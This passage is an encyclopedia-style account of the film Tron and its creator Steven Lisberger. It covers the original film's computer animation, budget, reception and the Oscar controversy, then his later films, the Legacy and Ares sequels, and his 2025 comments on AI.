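At 24 frames a second, an object that needs six numbers per frame takes 144 numbers for each second of movement. Two cycles and a moving camera need 432 numbers a second. The SIGGRAPH history archive's *TRON: Light Cycles and Tanks* lists a MAGI reel of four and a half minutes. A single object moving throughout that reel would take 38,880 numbers.

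The instant turn was easy because it only required changing one angle between two frames. A believable curve or a gradual stop was much harder, because the animators had to judge the spacing without seeing the motion. MAGI could send Taylor still pictures over a telephone line, but the computer could not play them back as movement. A camera photographed each finished frame from a very sharp screen. According to CGPress' *Looking back at how Tron pioneered digital filmmaking in 1982*, the team often first saw the motion when they projected the film.

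At Abel, Vitz could play a simplified version of a shot in real time before recording the detailed one, so Lisberger's statement about the computers in Cartoon Research (2023), that "there was no movement", is not true of Abel. Abel's lines took far less calculation to draw than MAGI's solid objects.

### Budget, box office and reviews

*Tron* cost about $17 million, well above Disney's early estimate of $10 million to $12 million. Nobody had known how to budget for the work after shooting, and the team kept finding ways to improve the look as they went along. The schedule also got tighter. Disney had intended to release the film at Christmas 1982 but brought it forward to 9 July to compete with *The Secret of NIMH*, an animated film by the former Disney animator Don Bluth. That put it in cinemas a few weeks after *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*. Lisberger told CinemaTech that Disney executives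 wished his film had been warm and fuzzy like *E.T.*

The film earned $4 million in its opening weekend, and its total was $33 million in the United States and Canada and about $17 million elsewhere. SlashFilm gives $33 million as the worldwide total, but that is the North American figure. Moviefone's *19 Things You Never Knew About Disney's 'Tron'* concludes that Disney lost money because cinemas keep about half of ticket sales, but its calculation leaves out the foreign receipts. Half of the full $50 million would have covered the production cost and left about $8 million for advertising, prints and distribution.

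*Tron* was a moderate success, with ticket sales of almost three times its budget, but Disney had expected much more and wrote off part of the cost. Disney had predicted at least $400 million in American merchandise sales. Wholesale merchandise sales came to a respectable $70 million, though wholesale and shop prices are not directly comparable.

Most critics found the film visually spectacular but its story weak, and they disagreed about how much the story mattered. Roger Ebert of the *Chicago Sun-Times* gave it four stars out of four and called it "a machine to dazzle and delight us". Gene Siskel of the *Chicago Tribune* also gave it four. *Variety* praised the visuals but thought that even computer-game enthusiasts would struggle to get involved in the plot. Janet Maslin of *The New York Times* disliked the effects too, calling them "loud, bright and empty".

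Lisberger blamed Tron's commercial performance partly on marketing that had not prepared parents for such a strange Disney film. He remembered the adults "freaking out" while their children wanted more. Audiences polled by CinemaScore gave the film an average grade of B+, which suggests that he remembered the reaction as more hostile than it was.

### The Academy Awards story

*Tron* received no Oscar nomination for visual effects, and many accounts say that the Academy disqualified it because it considered using computers cheating. Young's headline describes the film as "banned", and Wolfram reports that the Academy refused to consider it. SlashFilm's *Why TRON Was Disqualified From Being A Visual Effects Oscar Nominee* quotes Joseph Kosinski, the director of *Tron: Legacy*, saying in 2010 that the original was "disqualified". Kosinski had not worked on the original, and neither Young nor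 Wolfram cites an Academy document.

Lisberger himself claimed less. "The Academy thought we cheated by using computers," he said in 2002, according to Mental Floss' *12 Fascinating Facts About Tron*. In 2007 he told CinemaTech that the team had "found out" that someone had said this, so he was repeating something he had heard. When a co-producer of *Tron: Legacy* told Den of Geek in 2010 that the Academy had "eliminated" the film, Lisberger added only that it was not even nominated.

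Kroyer contradicts the story. "It wasn't disqualified," he told Film Stories. "It simply was not recognised at all." By his account, Taylor presented the effects to the Academy's voters and asked for questions. After an awkward silence, one voter asked what kind of camera the team had used. Kroyer thinks the voters did not understand what they were looking at and suspected the team of cheating. Kroyer may have heard about the meeting from Taylor, but if it took place, the Academy did consider the film.

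The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 55th Academy Awards* lists *E.T.* as the visual-effects winner and *Blade Runner* and *Poltergeist* as the other nominees. *Tron* was nominated for costume design and sound. The list mentions no disqualification, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the list covers only nominees and winners. Screen Daily reports that the rules between 1980 and 1995 allowed only two or three nominees for visual effects.

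Most likely, *Tron* was eligible and the voters passed it over. Distrust of computers is one possible reason. If the voters thought a computer had done the work, they were wrong about most of the film. It was an easy mistake to make in 1982, when McClain wrote that all the effects were computer-generated.

### Influence on computer animation

No other feature used *Tron*'s full backlit process, which was too slow and expensive. The computer sequences had much more influence. John Lasseter, then a young animator at Disney, saw the light cycles and thought, "This is it! This is the future!" He joined the Lucasfilm computer group that became Pixar, and later said that without *Tron* there would have been no *Toy Story*. *Film Stories* dates Pixar's founding to two years after he saw the sequence, but Pixar became a separate company in 1986.

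Some of the people who made the sequences had a more direct influence. Chris Wedge, an animator at MAGI, co-founded Blue Sky Studios, which later made *Ice Age*. Ken Perlin, also at MAGI, invented Perlin noise, a way of generating natural-looking irregular textures. Perlin developed it after *Tron*, whose surfaces are conspicuously smooth, although Wolfram says he developed it for the film. The team at Abel later developed software for making solid, shaded images. Vitz told Moltenbrey that it became part of Wavefront's software, which led to Maya, a program that effects artists used on *Tron: Legacy*.

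## Later films and the Tron sequels

After *Tron*, Lisberger left computer animation and directed two live-action features. Both did poorly, and he directed no more features after 1989. He returned to *Tron* as a producer of its 2010 and 2025 sequels, which other people wrote and directed.

### Hot Pursuit and Slipstream

*Hot Pursuit* (1987) is an action comedy about a student, played by John Cusack, who misses his flight to the Caribbean with his rich girlfriend and her family and sets off after them alone. The cast also includes Ben Stiller in one of his first film roles. Lisberger directed the film from his own story and wrote the screenplay with Steven Carabatsos. RKO Pictures produced it for about $4 million, less than a quarter of the cost of *Tron*, and Paramount distributed it. It took $4.2 million at the box office, so after the cinemas' share it probably did not earn back its cost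 before it reached video.

Lisberger next directed *Slipstream* (1989) for Gary Kurtz, who had produced the first two *Star Wars* films. Kurtz had declared bankruptcy in 1985, after investing in *The Dark Crystal* and *Return to Oz*, and *Slipstream* was his first production in four years. It was the first film from the British company Entertainment Film Productions and had a budget of about $15 million.

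*Slipstream* takes place after climate change has wrecked civilisation and left a huge wind circling the Earth. A small-time arms dealer (Bill Paxton) steals a prisoner from a lawman (Mark Hamill) to claim the reward. The prisoner (Bob Peck) turns out to be an android who killed his master at his master's request.

The android who outgrows his orders, an idea that recalls *Tron*, was in the script before Lisberger arrived. Charles Edward Pogue's original version borrowed its structure from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and sent a 14-year-old boy across a wasteland with a runaway android. Kurtz hired Lisberger in 1987 to direct the film and rework the script. Lisberger took the job because he wanted to make something about characters after the effects-heavy *Tron*. Tony Kayden did further rewrites and received the screenplay credit, so Lisberger is credited only as director.

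The crew filmed for ten weeks from March 1988, at Pinewood Studios near London and on location in Yorkshire and Turkey. Kurtz later said that the script had been much more violent, and that they never shot some violent scenes that would have made the plot easier to follow.

The film had a royal premiere in London in February 1989 and opened on 185 British screens in March. It took £349,470 in its first week, less than £1,900 a screen, and was down to 84 screens by the following weekend. It took about £600,000 in Britain and Australia combined. In the United States it went straight to video.

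Scott (2026), in *Mark Hamill's Forgotten '80s Movie Was Directed By A Legendary Sci-Fi Creative*, says *Slipstream* disappointed both critics and audiences, and cites its 43% score on Rotten Tomatoes. That score means three of seven reviews were favourable, which is weak evidence of what critics thought in 1989. The box-office figures are stronger evidence that the film disappointed audiences.

### Two decades of screenplays

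Lisberger spent most of the 1990s and 2000s writing screenplays. Studios optioned several, paying for the exclusive right to film them within a set period, but none became a film. Writers receive no screen credit for unproduced scripts, so his filmography has a 21-year gap between *Slipstream* and his next film, although he was still working.

In 2007, Lisberger was working on *Soul Code* with Jessica Chobot, a video-game journalist and presenter. It is his only project from this period with a known title, and it was never produced.

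Lisberger also tried for years to persuade Disney to make a sequel to *Tron*. Disney owned the property, so he could not take the idea to another studio. The company was willing to try smaller projects. In 2005 it let the animation director Ciro Nieli develop a *Tron* television series, which was never made, and the following year a small publisher began a *Tron* comic.

### Tron: Legacy

Work on the sequel began in 2007, when Brigham Taylor, a production executive at Disney, asked the writers Adam Horowitz and Edward Kitsis for a treatment, a prose outline of the story. According to Shipley's *Celebrate 10 Years of TRON*, first published in Disney's fan magazine in 2010, the original creative team was Taylor and the producers Sean Bailey and Justin Springer. Joseph Kosinski, who had never made a feature, became the director.

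In the story they developed, Kevin Flynn disappeared in 1989. His grown-up son Sam finds him inside a computer world that Flynn built after the events of the first film. Clu, a Program Flynn made in his own likeness to create a perfect system, has held him prisoner there for two decades and now plans to invade the real world. Jeff Bridges plays both Flynn and Clu, with his face made digitally younger for Clu.

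Disney was not sure the time was right, so the team secretly made an effects test of nearly three minutes. They showed it to almost 6,500 people at the end of a Disney panel at the 2008 Comic-Con, a fan convention in San Diego. Some people were already leaving when the moderator announced a surprise. The footage shows a light-cycle chase in a dark version of the computer world. The pursuer destroys the other rider and turns out to have the face of the young Bridges. Bridges then appears at his real age, as Flynn. Shipley reports that the applause was deafening, and Kosinski called the reaction "the push to get it a full green light".

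Disney had also paid for a test before committing to the first film, to find out whether Lisberger's technique would work. By 2008 few people doubted that computers could produce the pictures. The greater uncertainty was whether audiences wanted another *Tron*, and a convention was a friendly place to gauge their interest.

In March 2010, Kosinski told the *Los Angeles Times* that he thought the main shoot had taken 70 days, ten more than Lisberger's. He built real sets where he could. The costumes had working lamps, so he could film the glowing lines directly, whereas Lisberger's crew had added them frame by frame. Logan had flooded his sets with light, but Kosinski had to keep his very dim because the suits looked good only in a dark room.

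Disney released *Tron: Legacy* in the United States on 17 December 2010. It grossed $410 million worldwide on a budget of $170 million. If Disney received about half of that gross, it had roughly $35 million left for marketing after production costs, before any income from video and merchandise. Critics were divided. An animated series, *Tron: Uprising*, followed in 2012 and ran for 19 episodes.

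### Lisberger as producer

Shipley's article credits Lisberger with the vision behind the original film but describes no work by him on the sequel, focusing instead on Bailey, Springer and Kosinski. Because the article was an official account for fans, Shipley had every reason to feature the creator of *Tron* prominently, so the omission suggests that Lisberger did not run the production from day to day.

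Lisberger told Den of Geek that he was impressed by how "relentlessly determined" Kosinski and Bailey were to make the technology do exactly what they wanted, and he described Kosinski as "the conductor". He compared computer graphics to a tiger. His own team had been amazed just to catch it by the tail, he said, while the younger film-makers were training it to jump through hoops.

Lisberger contributed the original design. Springer recalled that Kosinski went to Lisberger first and asked to see his material, and that Lisberger brought out a big book of the art that Mead and Moebius had made for *Tron*. Kosinski kept its basic principles and developed them with modern tools. He was also able to return to an idea from Mead's first drawings that Lisberger had been forced to drop, a light cycle with a visible rider whose body forms part of its shape. Lisberger said that the new cycle looked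 much more like what his team had hoped for.

Lisberger and Kosinski started with different ideas of how the computer world should look. Lisberger held that other films used computers to imitate reality, while *Tron* showed the landscape that computers would produce if left to themselves. Kosinski wanted a world that looked physically real, with mountains, rain and fog. Springer said the writers explained the change within the story: the system had been running on its own for decades, like an isolated island where species evolve, and Flynn had been reshaping it to resemble the world he came from.

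Lisberger thought it "pretty spectacular" that the film could look so realistic and still look like *Tron*. He had recently restored the original for Blu-ray, and when the restoration software drew guide lines over a frame, he could not tell them from the lines already in the picture.

Lisberger had a similar experience when technicians scanned Bridges with a laser to create Clu. He pointed out that he had made up such a laser for the first film. By his account, they missed the irony and told him that of course it had come true, since he had made it up.

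He also has a small part in the film, as a character called Shaddix.

Lisberger explained the 28-year gap by saying that the children who loved *Tron* had to "grow up and be powerful enough to make this movie". The people who made the sequel fit this pattern. Bailey was 12 when he saw *Tron* with his father, and Horowitz and Kitsis both remembered being dropped off at a mall to see it. But Lisberger's explanation accounts less well for Disney's years of turning him down than for the support the sequel found in 2007. The first film's disappointing results are a simpler reason for those refusals. It is also unclear whether his years of lobbying had anything to do with Taylor's approach to the writers.

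Lisberger presented the sequel as a more realistic treatment of his old subject. He said the first film was mythic, while this one was about how technology can affect individual lives and "come between a father and a son". Even he was surprised by people's wish to be constantly connected. "I have no one to blame but myself," he told JoBlo, a film website, since he had predicted that everyone would become part of a cyber-reality.

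### The cancelled third film

Lisberger announced a third film in October 2010, two months before *Legacy* opened. Horowitz and Kitsis were to write it, but they left to develop a television series. David DiGilio took over in 2011 and Jesse Wigutow in 2012. Wigutow told Germain Lussier of the website io9 that the plan at that stage was a direct continuation of *Legacy*.

*Legacy* ended with Sam bringing Quorra, a Program, into the real world. Its planned sequel, *Tron: Ascension*, would have brought many more Programs across. According to TheWrap's *‘Tron 3’ Killed by Marvel and ‘Star Wars,’ Director Joseph Kosinski Says*, the script was complete and artists had storyboarded the whole film. News came out in March 2015 that Disney had approved it, with filming to start in Vancouver that October, but Disney had cancelled it by May.

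Kosinski blamed the cancellation on Disney's purchase of Marvel and Lucasfilm, whose *Avengers* and *Star Wars* films gave the studio safer ways to spend its money. Garrett Hedlund, who played Sam, blamed the failure of *Tomorrowland*, another expensive Disney science fiction film. Kosinski's reason probably explains why *Tron* had become a low priority, but it cannot explain the timing, because Disney had already owned both companies for more than two years when it approved the film. Hedlund's explanation fits the date better because *Tomorrowland* opened in the same month as the cancellation.

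### Tron: Ares

In March 2017, reports emerged that Disney was planning a fresh start, with Jared Leto as producer and star. Leto was to play Ares, a character from the *Ascension* drafts. The film then took eight years to reach cinemas:

- **August 2020:** Disney hired Garth Davis to direct, with Wigutow still writing.
- **January 2023:** Davis left, and Joachim Rønning soon replaced him.
- **August 2023:** Filming should have begun in Vancouver, but strikes by American writers and actors delayed it.
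- **January to May 2024:** Rønning shot the film.
- **10 October 2025:** Disney released it in the United States.

In *Tron: Ares*, a company run by the grandson of the first film's villain can print Programs into the real world as soldiers, but they fall apart after 29 minutes. The company sends Ares to steal a piece of Flynn's code that would make them permanent. Ares becomes self-aware, changes sides and meets Flynn, who gives him the code. Bridges is the only actor from the earlier films to return in a new performance.

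D23 (2025) lists six producers: Bailey, Leto, Emma Ludbrook, Jeffrey Silver, Springer and Lisberger. Lisberger was also a creative consultant, and he and MacBird share the credit for creating the characters. With six producers, the producer credit alone shows little about how much he did.

There is better evidence that Lisberger influenced the premise of *Ares*. Springer traced the film to a conversation with him about the origins of *Tron* during the making of *Legacy*. Lisberger said that when he lived near MIT in the 1970s, people were fascinated by the idea of meeting aliens, and he wondered what would happen if the new intelligence came from inside a machine, made by people but outside their control. That is close to the plot of *Ares*. But Springer told the story while promoting the film, when a link to the original was useful, and several writers had worked on the script since that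 conversation.

Kosinski, an executive producer on *Ares*, was less inclined to see the film as a continuation of his own work, and called it a parallel story. He said it used some set pieces and visuals from *Ascension* but "really inverted the story", as quoted in SlashFilm's *Why Tron: Legacy's Director Doesn't View Ares As A Sequel To His Story*.

The film cost between $180 million and $220 million and grossed $142 million. Analysts estimated that Disney lost more than $130 million on it. Critics were about as divided as they had been over *Legacy*.

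| Film | Budget | Worldwide gross | Gross divided by budget | Favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | CinemaScore grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tron* | $17 million | $50 million | 2.9 | 60% | B+ |
| *Tron: Legacy* | $170 million | $410 million | 2.4 | 51% | B+ |
| *Tron: Ares* | $180–220 million | $142 million | 0.6–0.8 | 52% | B+ |

Opening-weekend audiences gave all three films the same grade, and critics scored the two sequels almost identically. The collapse in ticket sales for *Ares* was therefore probably due more to low initial interest than to viewers' opinions of the film.

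The closing scenes set up another sequel. Ares goes looking for Sam and Quorra, and a disc that once belonged to Sark transforms the defeated company head. After a loss this large, Disney is unlikely to spend as much on *Tron* again soon.

### His remarks on AI in 2025

Because *Ares* is about artificial intelligence, interviewers asked Lisberger about the technology. Disney had considered an AI-generated version of the Bit as a companion for Flynn, but dropped the plan before filming to avoid controversy. The finished film has a Bit much like the one from 1982.

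At Comic-Con in July 2025, Lisberger called the film an allegory of AI, which he said had "become real life, and that's even more far out than the film" (That Hashtag Show, 2025). On the same panel, Leto said the first *Tron* had "rattled my imagination" (Newsday, 2025). He was ten when it came out, the age Lisberger had named in his theory about the gap.

Lisberger said more in that October's issue of the British magazine *SFX*, which SlashFilm's *Tron's Creator Thinks The Original Disney Movie Got One Thing Very Wrong* quotes. He had heard that people were shocked by AI's mistakes and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). He called the mistakes "a blessing" and "quite charming", and said an AI that never made any would frighten him much more. He was tired of apocalyptic predictions and wanted artists to "kick this technology around before it kicks us around". He had given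 much the same advice about computers in 1982, when he urged people to get their hands on the machines that scared them.

Lisberger had been saying since at least 2010 that he and his colleagues had been naive and optimistic. SlashFilm quotes him saying only that, though its headline suggests that he had come to see an error in the original film.

He sounded more worried in an interview with the entertainment site Polygon. He said people have to accept many limits on themselves, while AI was "an entity that potentially has no limitations", and he asked whether anyone wanted such a version of themselves. He suggested that people might envy AI's ability to think and that it might envy their bodies. In another part of the interview, quoted by Yardbarker, he called AI "a form of mirror" that would probably reveal more about people than about technology.

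Lisberger's cheerful and anxious remarks about AI can be reconciled because in both he treats limits as a good thing, and an AI that makes mistakes still has limits. He had taken a similar view of art in 2010, when he told Den of Geek that artists work best under restrictions and that being able to do anything was a danger.

In the Polygon interview, he also asked whether people would be the parent to AI or it would start treating them like children. "One of us is going to have to be dominant," he said. By then he had been thinking of software in family terms for at least 15 years. In 2010 he described Clu, the Program that imprisons its maker, as Flynn's "cyber-son".
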